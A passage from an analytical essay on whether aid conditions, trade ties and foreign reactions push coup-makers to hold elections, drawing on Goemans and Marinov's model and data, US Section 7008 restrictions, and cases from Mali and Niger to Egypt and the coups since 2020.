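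Supplies can stop without a coup, for instance if the supplier runs out of money. The value of the status quo then falls back to 0.45, but the officers keep their skills, so a coup attempt worth 0.48 becomes attractive again. A government that relied on supplies to offset the effects of training could be in more danger than if it had accepted neither supplies nor training.

President Mohammad Najibullah of Afghanistan survived a coup attempt by his own defence minister in March 1990, while Soviet aid was still arriving. The aid ended at the start of 1992, important commanders in the north changed sides, and his government fell that April. This was a collapse during a civil war rather than a typical coup, and the rebels were already strong. But commanders who had stayed loyal while the supplies lasted had much less reason to do so afterwards.

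### Telling skills and supplies apart

The two effects should last for different lengths of time. If the skills officers learn in training raise coup risk, the risk should stay high for years after the courses end and decline only as the graduates retire. If continuing supply lowers coup risk, the protection should disappear soon after deliveries stop, however much equipment the army has already received. The protection should be greatest where the army cannot buy parts elsewhere and where officers expect the supplier to punish a coup.

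Kinne's dataset is a useful start because it separates agreements on training from those on procurement, defence industry and research. Rahman counted broad and narrow agreements together. Comparing countries that had only training agreements with countries that had only procurement agreements would come closer to separating the effect of skills from the effect of supplies. However, about half of the agreements signed in a typical year are general ones that may cover both training and procurement.

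The dates are a bigger obstacle, because Kinne could establish the intended duration of only about half the agreements. For the rest, he estimated the end date by adding the median duration to the year of signature. A study of whether coups rise when agreements expire would therefore often use the wrong year. It would also have few cases, since by Rahman's count only 43 agreements had ended while nearly 800 were still active.

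A treaty also does not show which supplies arrived. Researchers would need yearly records of parts, ammunition and maintenance, along with the terms on which each supplier could stop deliveries. To see whether the most skilled officers also had the most to lose, they would need records of individual officers, which studies of training lack.

The most informative cases would be supply interruptions unrelated to the recipient's own politics. Russia's arms exports fell sharply after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so some armies that depended on Russian parts probably received fewer, though their own governments had not caused the shortage. Researchers could compare these armies with similar ones supplied from elsewhere and check whether coup attempts rose most where many officers had trained abroad. Kinne's published data stop in 2010, so researchers would first have to update them.

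## Why aid conditions led coup-makers to hold elections

After the Cold War, Western donors told coup-makers that aid would resume if they held elections. This gave the new rulers a way to regain the aid, whereas a cutoff alone would only have punished them. Marinov and Goemans (2013) argue in *Coups and Democracy* that this condition changed what happened after coups. Most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most after that led to competitive elections. The countries that relied most on Western aid held elections first.

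### Coups and elections from 1960 to 2004

In Goemans and Marinov's draft of the study, *Electoral Reversals* (2011), 25% of the 167 coups from 1960 to 1990 (about 42) led to competitive elections within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 coups from 1991 to 2004 (about 32). The later share was two-thirds in a version from the following year, according to *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. Reclassifying three of the later coups would be enough to explain the difference. In both versions, most coups after 1990 led to competitive elections, while most earlier ones did not.

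Goemans and Marinov counted coups somewhat differently from Powell and Thyne. They included only successful seizures of power, even if the new leader lasted only briefly. They also included some rebel takeovers, such as Idriss Déby's in Chad, which a definition limited to state insiders leaves out. When a country had several coups in one year, they analyzed only the last.

In their data, an election is competitive if opposition is legal, more than one party may take part and the leader's own office is up for election. In both periods, the coup leader was out of power after roughly three-quarters of these elections. After the Cold War, international observers judged 82% of the ones they monitored to be free of fraud, though an honest vote need not lead to a lasting democracy.

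### The rules that donors adopted

The American ban on aid after coups is older than the change in coup-makers' behavior that it is supposed to explain. Members of Congress feared a coup in El Salvador, so the aid law for fiscal year 1985 barred money for that country if its military deposed the elected president. The next year's law extended the ban to every country, and every foreign aid appropriation since has contained some version of it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

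The current version, Section 7008, applies when a military coup or decree removes a "duly elected" head of government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). It also applies when the military plays a decisive part in a coup but does not act alone. It bars direct assistance to the government, including economic and security aid, until an elected government takes office.

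The ban has many gaps. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of 2023, its exceptions included an account for Europe and Central Asia, some aid to particular countries such as Egypt and Pakistan, and aid that the president considers necessary for national security. Congress added a waiver in fiscal year 2023. The law does not define "duly elected", and it sets no deadline for certifying that a coup has occurred, so officials can avoid the ban by not reaching a decision. The ban also does not apply when soldiers overthrow an unelected ruler.

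Goemans and Marinov's draft dates the American ban to 1997, more than a decade too late. The law already covered every country in the late 1980s, so it cannot by itself explain why coup-makers began to hold elections after 1991. The more likely explanation is that Washington became more willing to enforce such rules once it no longer feared losing an ally to the Soviet Union.

The European Community made a comparable commitment in 1991. It suspended aid after coups in Haiti in 1991, Burundi in 1993, Comoros in 1995, Niger in 1996, Sierra Leone in 1997 and Pakistan in 1999. Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement of 2000, a treaty between the European Union and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, allows either side to call for consultations if it believes the other has violated democratic principles. If the consultations fail, it can suspend cooperation as a last resort. In practice, these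 consultations give the European Union and a junta a chance to bargain over an election date. Unlike the American ban, Article 96 can also apply when the deposed leader was a dictator.

African and American regional organisations adopted their own rules. In the Lomé Declaration of 2000, the Organization of African Unity agreed to suspend governments that took power unconstitutionally and to give them up to six months to restore constitutional order before it imposed sanctions. Its successor, the African Union, kept the suspension policy, and a charter in force since 2012 also bars coup-makers from standing in the elections that restore civilian rule. The Organization of American States agreed in 1991 to meet within ten days of any interruption of democratic government. Since 1997 its members have been able to suspend a country whose elected government was overthrown by force. These organisations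 have little aid to withhold, so their rules probably matter most when larger donors withhold aid in response.

### Two decisions for the plotter

The plotter's calculation so far has covered only whether to attempt a coup. Marinov and Goemans's model, in its 2011 draft version, also includes the decision about what to do with power afterwards.

1. The plotter either attempts a coup or accepts the status quo, which is worth *s* to him.
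2. The coup succeeds with probability *a*. A failed coup is worth 0.
3. If the coup succeeds, he either calls elections or tries to keep power. Elections are worth *e*, the value he places on the policies that voters would choose.
4. If he tries to keep power, he manages it with probability *b*. Keeping power is worth 1, and losing it is worth 0.

The way to solve the model is to start at the end. Someone who has already seized power compares *b* with *e*, so he keeps power if his chance of holding on is higher than the value he places on an elected outcome. The value of success is therefore whichever of the two is larger, and he attempts a coup when

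*a* × (the larger of *b* and *e*) > *s*.

The trained officers in the running example have a 0.6 chance of success and a status quo worth 0.45. We assume they have a 0.8 chance of keeping power without conditions on aid and a 0.3 chance with them. The table shows what three plotters do, depending on how much they value an elected outcome. The number in brackets is what a coup attempt is worth to each plotter.

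| Value of an elected outcome | No conditions (0.8 chance of keeping power) | Conditions (0.3 chance of keeping power) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Attempts a coup, keeps power (0.48) | No attempt (0.18) |
| 0.5 | Attempts a coup, keeps power (0.48) | No attempt (0.30) |
| 0.78 | Attempts a coup, keeps power (0.48) | Attempts a coup, holds elections (0.468) |

All three plotters behave alike without conditions. When aid is conditional, the two who dislike what voters would choose do not attempt a coup, while the third seizes power to hold a vote. Conditions therefore reduce the number of coups and change who attempts them. A smaller cut than the one from 0.8 to 0.3 would be enough, because in the example the first two plotters give up once their chance of keeping power falls below 0.75.

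The model assumes that donors affect a coup-maker's chance of keeping power much more than the chance of seizing it. This is reasonable because a coup is usually over before a foreign government can respond. After 1990, even France, which had troops stationed in several African countries, seldom tried to influence a coup while it was under way. Once in power, a junta has to pay soldiers and officials every month, often while rivals are plotting against it, and donors have time to make demands.

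In the model, even a plotter with no wish to rule can gain from seizing power and holding an election if the government has moved far enough from what voters want. Goemans and Marinov call this a guardian coup, and give Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Bangladesh in 2007 as examples. Other coup-makers have seized power to stop voters from getting their way. Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup in Chile removed an elected socialist, and the Greek colonels seized power in 1967 shortly before an election that the left was expected to win. An election would have brought back the policies these officers opposed.

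Coup-makers do not always agree on whether to hold elections. After Turkey's 1960 coup, General Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian rule, while some younger officers wanted to stay in power and reform the country. Gürsel's side won. In Egypt after 1952, General Naguib lost a similar dispute to Gamal Abdel Nasser. Donors may influence such disputes without changing anyone's preferences, because officers who favour elections can point out that the army will run short of money without them.

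### What the aid figures show

To test the argument, Goemans and Marinov followed each country from a successful coup until it held a competitive election or had another coup. For each year, they recorded whether the country held an election and how much it depended on aid, measured as the previous year's aid divided by GDP. They ran separate logistic regressions for the years before and after the end of the Cold War. They ended the later period in 2001 to exclude the effects of changes in donor policy after the September 11 attacks and of China's growing presence in poorer countries.

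The table gives the coefficients from the draft, with standard errors in brackets. A positive coefficient means elections were more likely. A coefficient about twice its standard error is statistically significant by the usual standard.

| Factor | 1960–1990 | 1991–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid as a share of GDP | −0.25 (1.70) | 2.71 (0.84) |
| Income per person (log) | 0.00 (0.14) | 0.02 (0.20) |
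| Economic growth | −1.82 (1.46) | 5.16 (1.67) |
| Former French colony | −0.78 (0.45) | 0.92 (0.32) |
| Elected government before the coup | 0.59 (0.33) | 0.30 (0.38) |
| Soldiers carried out the coup | −1.55 (0.45) | −0.45 (0.35) |
| Years since the coup | −0.12 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.02) |

After 1991, countries that depended more on aid held elections sooner. An extra ten percentage points of GDP in aid was associated with about 31% higher odds of an election in a given year, enough to raise a yearly chance of 15% to about 19%. The draft gives a larger contrast, with a yearly chance of 12% in a country with very low aid dependence and 30% in one with very high dependence. Real countries differ by less than this, because the draft sets "very low" at two standard deviations below the average. Aid averaged 9% of GDP in the full sample, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so "very low" would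 mean a negative amount of aid.

At a constant yearly chance of 12%, a country would have about a 47% chance of an election within five years, and at 30% it would have about an 83% chance. Even 47% is well above the 25% of coups that led to elections during the Cold War. Something other than the amount of aid must therefore have made elections more common everywhere, perhaps pressure from regional organisations or a general belief that a respectable government has to win a vote.

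For the years before 1991, the estimate for aid is close to zero, but it is so imprecise that the data are compatible with an effect as large as the later one. The two coefficients differ by about 3.0, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the two samples are treated as independent, so the difference is not statistically significant. The draft gives good evidence that aid dependence went with faster elections after the Cold War, but weaker evidence that this was new, because that claim depends on comparing the two periods.

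The result for former French colonies strengthens the case that outside pressure mattered. After 1991, their odds of holding an election in a given year were about two and a half times those of other countries, though they had been, if anything, lower before. France had long been ready to use money and soldiers to influence its former colonies, so a change in what the French government wanted should have had a visible effect there. Goemans and Marinov find the result for economic growth puzzling, because growth should make it easier for a junta to stay in power without a vote, yet after 1991 it was associated with more elections.

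### Pressure, poverty or the end of Soviet support

Aid is largest as a share of GDP in very poor countries, so aid dependence could reflect a weak government rather than donor pressure. A junta in a poor country may hold elections because it cannot govern, regardless of donor pressure. The regressions are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation because they control for income, which had no association with elections in either period. Poor countries were also just as poor before 1991, when aid dependence did not visibly speed elections.

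Changes in aid after coups are better evidence. Before 1991, aid did not change on average after a coup. After 1991, it fell by 20% between the year before the coup and the year of the coup, and countries that held elections were much more successful at getting it back. Poverty would not produce that pattern. The average cut was fairly small, at less than 2% of GDP for a country whose aid was worth 9% of GDP. But a junta that promises elections on its first day may escape a cut, so the average probably understates the threat that coup-makers faced.

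A harder problem is that donors may give more aid because they expect elections. If a junta announces in its third year that it will hold a vote in its fourth, donors may increase aid immediately. The regression would then link the third year's aid to the fourth year's election, even though the planned election caused the increase in aid. Measuring aid a year before the election therefore does not solve the problem. Measuring it in the year before the coup would be a better test.

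The end of the Soviet Union could explain the same pattern in two ways. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, stresses that a major source of aid to poor countries disappeared very quickly, which left juntas with no alternative source of aid when Western donors made demands. In this account, the loss of Soviet support is part of the reason Western conditions worked. The rival explanation is that Soviet clients ran out of money and would have had to open up politically even if Western donors had demanded nothing.

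If the rival explanation were right, countries that had relied on Moscow should have changed most. The large shift in former French colonies suggests otherwise, because most had been closer to Paris, although a few, such as Benin and Congo, had declared themselves Marxist. The fall in Western aid after coups also shows that donors changed their behaviour. But Western aid policy changed at almost the same time as the Soviet Union collapsed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The evidence supports the view that conditions worked when juntas had no alternative patron, but it does not show that they would have worked if another patron had been available.

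### Which plotters gave up

Aid conditions can raise the share of successful coups that lead to elections even if they never persuade a junta to hold elections. Suppose there are ten groups of plotters, each with a 0.6 chance of success. Four value an elected outcome at 0.78 and six at 0.2. Without conditions, all ten attempt a coup, about six succeed, and none holds elections. With conditions, only the four attempt a coup, and every group that succeeds holds elections. The share of successful coups that lead to elections rises from 0% to 100%.

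But if the other six had also attempted coups, they would have tried to keep power rather than hold elections, because a 0.3 chance of holding on is better than an elected outcome worth 0.2. Elections would then have followed only 40% of successful coups. In this example, the rest of the rise comes from plotters who gave up before attempting a coup. A donor who looks only at the coups that happen will overestimate how often aid conditions change a junta's mind and miss the coups those conditions prevented.

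The draft's figures imply that successful coups fell from more than five a year between 1960 and 1990 to about three a year between 1991 and 2004. Goemans reports a clear break in the number after 1992. He and Marinov accept that rising incomes and more professional armies may also have contributed, and that the decline had begun in the 1980s. They note that American policy was already turning against coups by then, especially in Latin America.

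The draft also includes a regression of coups themselves. After 1991, the odds of a coup against an elected government were less than a fifth of those against an unelected one, with income and past coups held constant. Before 1991, there was no significant difference. The model predicts the later gap because an elected government's policies are already close to what voters want, so a plotter who must hold a vote would mostly get the same policies back. If he values both the status quo and a new elected outcome at 0.45, a coup attempt is worth only 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27.

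In the same regression, the draft found no association between aid dependence and coups in either period. If conditions deterred plotters, coups should have become rarer in the countries that depended most on aid. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect, but the evidence that aid conditions led coup-makers to hold elections is stronger than the evidence that conditions prevented coups.

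### Mali in 1991 and Niger in 2010

In Mali in 1991, Moussa Traoré's one-party government refused demands for reform and fired on protesters, and the army overthrew him. The country held competitive elections a year later, according to Goemans and Marinov's *Putsch for Democracy* (2008), an earlier draft of their study. They contrast Mali with Greece, where the army took power during a political crisis in 1967, but the colonels ruled until a failed foreign intervention and the threat of war with Turkey brought them down.

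The contrast fits the theory, since the Greek coup took place when Western governments needed anti-communist allies. But the two armies also had different aims, as the Greek colonels had acted to stop an election while the soldiers in Mali sided with crowds demanding one. Mali might well have voted in 1992 without donor pressure. The American ban did not apply, because Traoré had never won a free election. The coup's leader, Amadou Toumani Touré, also benefited from giving up power, since Malians elected him president in 2002. Captain Sanogo overthrew him ten years later.

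Outside pressure is easier to see in Niger. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké took power in 1999, aid paid for about 80% of the government's operating budget. He promptly assured the European Union that elections would follow, and asked it for money. In February 2010, soldiers overthrew President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved parliament and used a referendum to extend his time in office. The junta's leader, General Salou Djibo, held a vote on a new constitution that October and elections in early 2011, which a former opposition leader won. Tandja's attempt to stay in office had made him unpopular, so there was domestic demand for an election in Niger too.

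Goemans points out that Djibo obtained immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before he held the elections. Immunity can determine whether a junta gives up power. Suppose that aid conditions cut a coup leader's chance of keeping power to 0.6, and that he values an elected outcome at 0.78 if he can retire safely but at only 0.5 if the new government might put him on trial. He would hold elections if he had immunity, because 0.78 is more than 0.6, but would otherwise try to keep power, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

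However, future plotters will notice if coup-makers receive immunity. A plotter in the same position who expects no immunity values a coup attempt at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, less than the status quo at 0.45. If he expects immunity, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.468, so he goes ahead. The African Union's ban on coup-makers standing for election reverses this trade-off. It makes a coup less attractive beforehand, but it gives a general who has already seized power another reason to delay the vote.

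### Trade as a gentler form of pressure

Conditions on aid work best on poor governments, because richer ones can manage without the money. Powell and Chacha (2016), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, argue that in richer economies trade and investment can push soldiers out of power without any threat from a donor. Coups create a lot of uncertainty, which traders and investors dislike. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, which had a coup in 1999, GDP per person fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. Soldiers are also poorly qualified to run an economy that depends on contracts and courts. A junta that cares about the economy, or about the army's share of it, may therefore restore civilian rule to reassure businesses.

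In the two-stage model, lost trade reduces the value of power but not the chance of keeping it. Suppose a junta still has a 0.8 chance of holding on, but ruling a shrinking economy is worth only 0.6 instead of 1. Keeping power is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The plotter who values an elected outcome at 0.5 would now hold elections after a coup. That makes the attempt worth only 0.30, so he does not start one. Lost trade therefore has the same result as aid conditions, even without any demands from donors.

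Powell and Chacha studied successful coups against authoritarian governments between 1950 and 2010 and recorded whether each country was a democracy three years later. This is a stricter test than whether it held an election, and only 27 of the 147 cases in their trade analysis met it. The predicted chance of being a democracy rose from 9% for a country at the 20th percentile of trade to 45% at the 80th. They controlled for income per person, years of authoritarian rule, military government, the number of democracies in the region and the Cold War. Countries that relied more on formal contracts or had more complex exports were also more likely to become democracies, but private investment had no significant association with the outcome.

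The main weakness is that Powell and Chacha measured trade dependence by the total value of imports and exports, without dividing it by GDP. A large country can therefore have a higher total than a small country that depends on a single export, even if trade is a small part of the large country's economy. Controlling for income per person does not correct for this, because it does not account for population. Some of the result may mean only that countries with large economies are more likely to become democracies after a coup.

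Egypt and Thailand also suggest that economic losses may not be enough to remove a determined junta. Powell and Chacha describe how investors sued Egypt's government after the 2013 coup, and how factory output and consumer confidence fell in Thailand after the 2014 coup. But Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who led Egypt's coup, became president the following year and stayed in office. Thailand's junta did not hold a general election until 2019, and its leader remained prime minister afterwards. A donor can at least offer money for holding elections by a set date, while traders and investors offer nothing for doing so, and some will return once a junta looks stable, whether or not it has held a vote.

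## When conditions on aid fail to bind

A promise to restore aid after elections influences a junta only if the donor recognises that a coup has taken place and is willing to cut aid because of it. The junta also has to need the aid and have no other patron ready to replace it, and the donor has to ask for something the junta cannot fake. In many of the coups since 2020, at least one of these requirements was missing.

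### Elections that leave the coup-maker in charge

Thailand's junta met the American condition for resuming aid without giving up power. The United States banned aid after the 2014 coup and lifted the ban after the 2019 elections, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the coup's leader remained prime minister. The law requires a "democratically elected government", and the secretary of state decides whether a government qualifies.

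In *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy*, published by Oxford University Press, the political scientist Oisín Tansey argues that rulers often hold elections for show and rig them to be sure of winning. Hun Sen, who carried out a coup in Cambodia in 1997, won the election held there a year later. That election still counts as part of the trend towards elections after coups.

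Tansey also cites the Polity index of democracy. On its 21-point scale, countries that had coups after 1991 gained less than one point on average over five years. This average depends heavily on the starting point. If the comparison begins before the coup, a democracy that is overthrown and later restored shows no change. An average can also hide large gains in some countries and large losses in others. The figure is good evidence that coups seldom improve a country's government, but weaker evidence that conditions on aid achieve nothing, because some of those countries might have ended up worse without them.

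In the running example, the threat of losing aid cut a junta's chance of keeping power from 0.8 to 0.3, which deterred the two plotters who disliked what voters would choose. If a rigged election always works and brings the aid back, the chance returns to 0.8, and both attempt a coup and stay in power. But if rigging fails one time in ten, the chance is only 0.72. A coup attempt is then worth 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432 to them, less than the status quo, which they value at 0.45, so they do nothing. Donors can therefore deter some plotters without guaranteeing a fair vote. Election observers who make rigging a little riskier can deter plotters who were close to indifferent, though not those with much to gain.

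### Whether coups against dictators bring democracy

The share of successful coups against dictatorships that led to democracy within two years rose from 14% in 1950–1989 to 40% in 1990–2015. Counting transitions to democracy is a stricter test than counting elections, and the rise fits the argument that donors' conditions changed what juntas did. But half of the later coups still replaced one dictatorship with another, down only slightly from 56% during the Cold War. The share that removed the leader but left the regime in place fell more, from about a third to a tenth.

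These figures exclude coups against democracies. Countries often return to democracy soon after such coups, and counting that as a benefit of the coup would credit soldiers with restoring the democracy they had overthrown.

Political scientists disagree about whether coups made any of these transitions more likely. Military dictatorships, for example, have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to become democracies, so coups and democratization can be correlated even if coups have no effect. A fixed-effects regression deals with this by comparing each unit with itself at different times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant. The disagreement is about whether the unit should be a regime or a country.

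The regression can compare the years just after a coup with other years under the same dictatorship, defined as the unbroken rule of one group. Across 285 dictatorships from 1950 to 2015, this comparison shows no significant association between successful coups and a change to democracy during or after the Cold War. A recent coup was associated with a higher chance of a new dictatorship, by about 19 percentage points during the Cold War and 27 after it.

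The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this comparison leaves out some of the most relevant cases. The junta that overthrew President Tandja of Niger in 2010 held elections and was gone the following year. Its whole time in power came just after a coup, so it has no other years for comparison and drops out of the estimate. Eight of the 16 such short-lived regimes from 1990 to 2015 gave way to democracy. Miller prefers to compare years within the same country, and by that method coups after the Cold War are associated with a change to democracy.

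Four of the eight do not support his argument, because those regimes had come to power by overthrowing a democracy, as in Mali in 2012 and Thailand in 2006. The disagreement therefore depends on the other four, which were short-lived regimes in Haiti, Guinea-Bissau, Niger and Egypt. Egypt's transition in 2012 is a doubtful success, since the army overthrew the new president about a year later.

Miller's comparison seems better suited to the question, because the other method excludes juntas that left quickly and is therefore a poor way to measure how long juntas stay. But four countries are too few to support a general rule, and under both methods, coups against dictators make a new dictatorship more likely.

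Pressure at home also affects what happens after a coup. Coups tend to bring democratic change when large crowds are already demanding it, while successful coups without such crowds tend to make a country more autocratic. Some elections that look like responses to donors may therefore be more the result of protests, as perhaps in Mali in 1991. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* reports that juntas gave up executive power in half of its 32 cases. The possible reasons it discusses include the unity of the army and the strength of parties and civil society. Many of those withdrawals nearly failed, because rival officers who wanted to stay in power often attempted coups of their own.

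### Naming a coup

American officials have found several ways to avoid applying the ban on aid. When Honduran soldiers forced the president into exile in 2009, the State Department called it a coup d'état but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and the courts had endorsed it. When commanders in Burkina Faso pressed the president to resign during mass protests in 2014, US officials called it a "popular uprising". After Chad's president died on the battlefield in 2021, a military council took power instead of the head of the National Assembly, who was next in line, and officials did not call that a coup either. When Sudan's army removed the civilian government later that year, the State Department used the term "military takeover" instead of "coup", as the International Crisis Group pointed out.

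The United States sometimes suspends aid even when it avoids the word "coup". It did so in Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, much as if the ban had applied. It also suspended most of a $700 million package for Sudan in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"An Epidemic of Coups" in Africa?*. Acting outside the ban lets officials restart programmes when they choose, whereas a formal decision binds them until an elected government takes office. This can help in negotiations, because a donor can restore some aid in return for each concession a junta makes.

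It also makes the threat less predictable. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, note that governments and international organisations often have clear written policies on coups but rarely apply them consistently, so coup leaders have to guess whether they will be applied. Suppose some angry officers value the status quo at 0.30 and have no interest in holding elections. If they are sure that donors will cut aid, their chance of keeping power is 0.3 and an attempt is worth 0.18, so they hold back. If they think a cut is 50% likely, their chance of keeping power is 0.55 and an attempt is worth 0.33, so they go ahead. A cut would have to be at least 60% likely to deter them.

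Timing is another problem. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Brewer 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations guide for US officials, warns that declaring a coup too early can help it succeed, because the declaration treats the president as already gone while loyal troops may still be able to save him. Waiting too long can also look like acceptance. Soldiers overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, in the summer of 2023. Washington was still weighing its legal position in late August, when Sarah Harrison wrote *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger*, and applied the restriction in October.

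### How much a junta loses

Even when Washington declares that a coup has taken place, the ban on aid may do the junta little harm. In practice it mostly stops military aid run by the State Department and Pentagon programmes that train and equip foreign forces. Humanitarian aid and some health programmes can continue, as can many projects run by private organisations. These exceptions protect people who had no part in the coup, but they also spare the junta the blame for the clinic closures and food shortages that a wider ban could cause.

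Other measures can add to the penalty for a coup. After the coup in Niger, the United States also ended the country's privileges under an African trade programme. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, suspended a $450 million programme in Burkina Faso. But development projects do not pay soldiers' wages, so a junta can survive losing a planned road more easily than Major Wanké's junta could have survived losing the aid that paid most of Niger's running costs in 1999.

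Donors can also freeze the coup leaders' own assets or refuse them visas. Brewer considers such sanctions generally more effective than trade embargoes, which can turn the population against the countries imposing them. But freezing assets works only if the coup leaders have money in the international financial system, and in coup-prone countries they rarely do.

The United States now has less development aid to withhold because the Trump administration dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025. A government that has already lost its American aid for unrelated reasons has little to fear from an aid ban. Washington can still promise new money in return for elections, but the promise would only influence a junta that believed the money would arrive.

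A coup leader can also stand to lose more by leaving office than any donor can offer him. More than a third of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who leave regularly. A safe exit may therefore matter more to him than restored aid, which is why Brewer suggests that the United States could help arrange immunity or exile. Such an arrangement may encourage the next plotter, as Niger's 2010 immunity deal may have done.

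### Egypt in 2013

In July 2013 the Egyptian army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, the country's first democratically elected president. The State Department never issued a decision on whether this was a coup. Washington froze some deliveries of military equipment but kept working closely with the new authorities. From fiscal year 2014 onwards, Congress made conditional aid available to Egypt despite the ban.

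American politicians disagreed about what cutting aid to Egypt would achieve. Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted to halt it. Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the money gave Washington influence. If the United States pulled away, Engel said, Egypt's rulers would ask, "Well, why do we have to listen to you?"

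Engel's argument holds only if Washington is prepared to use the influence that aid gives it. An army that expects the money whatever it does has no more reason to listen than one that has lost it. The freeze was a weak threat because Washington had already shown how much it wanted to keep the relationship when it refused to declare a coup.

A complete cut might not have worked either. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states immediately offered Egypt $12 billion, equal to roughly nine years of American military aid at about $1.3 billion a year. Gulf money could not easily replace American spare parts, but it could keep the government solvent while the generals waited for Washington to relent. The case shows how an important ally can escape a condition, but Washington never tried to enforce one, so the effect of enforcement is unknown.

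### Support, condemnation and rival patrons

Thyne and Hitch studied foreign reactions to coups more generally and found that they affect how democratic a country becomes afterward. They argue that a coup leader supported by democracies has a reason to hold elections, to keep that support and gain legitimacy at home, while one whom outsiders condemn is more likely to turn to authoritarian methods to survive.

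This finding is a better argument against condemnation that leaves a junta with nothing to gain from elections than against conditional aid cuts, which combine a threat with an offer. As with the figures on aid, causation may also run the other way, since democracies are more likely to support a junta that has already set an election date and to condemn one that is jailing its opponents.

*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that negative reactions shorten a coup leader's time in power. This is compatible with Thyne and Hitch's view, because a junta under pressure may rule more harshly and still fall sooner. But a donor who wants elections should care how the junta falls. If another group of officers overthrows it, the country has had two coups and may be no closer to a vote.

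Russia has given juntas in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, an alternative to Western support. Brewer writes that such partners reduce Washington's ability to influence what happens after a coup. Russian forces have so far failed to suppress the region's jihadists, but a junta may value them for protection against its own army. In Niger, Russia's small Africa Corps helped the junta defeat rebelling soldiers in August 2026. A rival patron can therefore keep a junta in power without replacing all the money that Western donors withdraw.

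In the running example, conditions reduced the chance of keeping power to 0.3. Suppose a rival patron's guards, money and diplomatic support raise it to 0.79, almost what it was without conditions. Even the plotter who values an elected outcome at 0.78 now slightly prefers trying to keep power. An attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.474 to each of the three plotters, more than the status quo's 0.45, so all three attempt a coup and try to keep power.

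If a less generous patron raised the chance of keeping power only to 0.76, the two plotters who dislike elections would still attempt a coup and stay in power, since an attempt would be worth 0.456. The third would seize power but hold elections. Below 0.75, the first two would not attempt a coup. Conditions can therefore still work when a rival patron exists, provided its help is limited or unreliable.

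Popular support can also help a junta resist outside pressure. Brewer notes that coup leaders often use nationalist feeling against such pressure, and broad sanctions make this easier. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (2026), Yekple and Mitkov argue that Africans who welcome a coup generally want the soldiers to remove a bad leader and then return to barracks. If so, support should weaken as a junta postpones elections, and outside pressure may work better after two years than in the first weeks.

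### Coups since 2020

Yekple and Mitkov count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, some of them in the same country. With Myanmar's in 2021, that is about two a year. Goemans and Marinov, whose count is broader, found about three a year from 1991 to 2004. Coups have become more frequent than in the 2010s, but not clearly more frequent than in the 1990s. The time soldiers stay in power after a coup has changed more than the frequency of coups.

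American restrictions provide a rough record of this because they stay in force until the US government certifies that an elected government is in place. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's accounts with Brewer's list from July 2026.

| Country | Coup | American coup restrictions | In force in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mali | 2020 and 2021 | From 2020 | Yes |
| Myanmar | 2021 | From 2021 | Yes |
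| Chad | 2021 | Not applied | No |
| Guinea | 2021 | From 2021, still in force in September 2025 | No |
| Sudan | 2021 | Already in force since the 1989 coup | Yes |
| Burkina Faso | 2022 | From 2022 | Yes |
| Niger | 2023 | From October 2023 | Yes |
| Gabon | 2023 | From October 2023, lifted after elections in 2025 | No |
| Madagascar | 2025 | None in force by July 2026 | No |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2025 | None in force by July 2026 | No |

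By July 2026, more than five years after the latest coups in Mali and Myanmar, Washington had not certified an elected government in either country. About three-quarters of the post-Cold War coups in Goemans and Marinov's draft led to competitive elections within five years. The two measures differ, because a junta can hold a competitive election that Washington refuses to recognise, and there are too few recent cases for a reliable percentage. Still, restrictions that have lasted this long have not produced the quick return to elected government that donors wanted.

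Sudan shows that a ban on aid may add little once it has become permanent. The ban there had been in force for more than 30 years when the army took full power in 2021. Congress had allowed some aid despite the ban after a change of government in 2019, and the generals went ahead with the coup even though it put that money at risk.

Soldiers seized power in both Niger and Gabon in 2023, and the United States applied the ban to both that October, according to the Congressional Research Service. Niger's junta turned to Russia and remains under restrictions. Gabon's junta stayed on better terms with the United States, which used its new waiver in 2024 to continue maritime security assistance there. Gabon held an election the following year. The contrast fits the argument about rival patrons. But Niger, unlike Gabon, was also fighting a war against jihadists, which gave its officers a reason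 to seek military help and an excuse to postpone an election.

Lifting a restriction is also weak evidence that a country has become democratic, as Thailand showed. The American law has no equivalent of the African Union's ban on coup leaders standing for election, so the United States can lift its restriction after a coup leader wins an election if the secretary of state accepts the vote as democratic.

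Weak responses to earlier coups may have encouraged later ones, but the evidence for this is limited. In *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, Chin and Kirkpatrick reviewed all eleven successful and failed coup attempts in Africa between August 2020 and November 2022 and found relatively little sign that one directly caused another. Officers may still have noticed that other juntas survived, but plotters are unlikely to give this publicly as a reason, so case histories could easily miss it.

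### American policy in 2026

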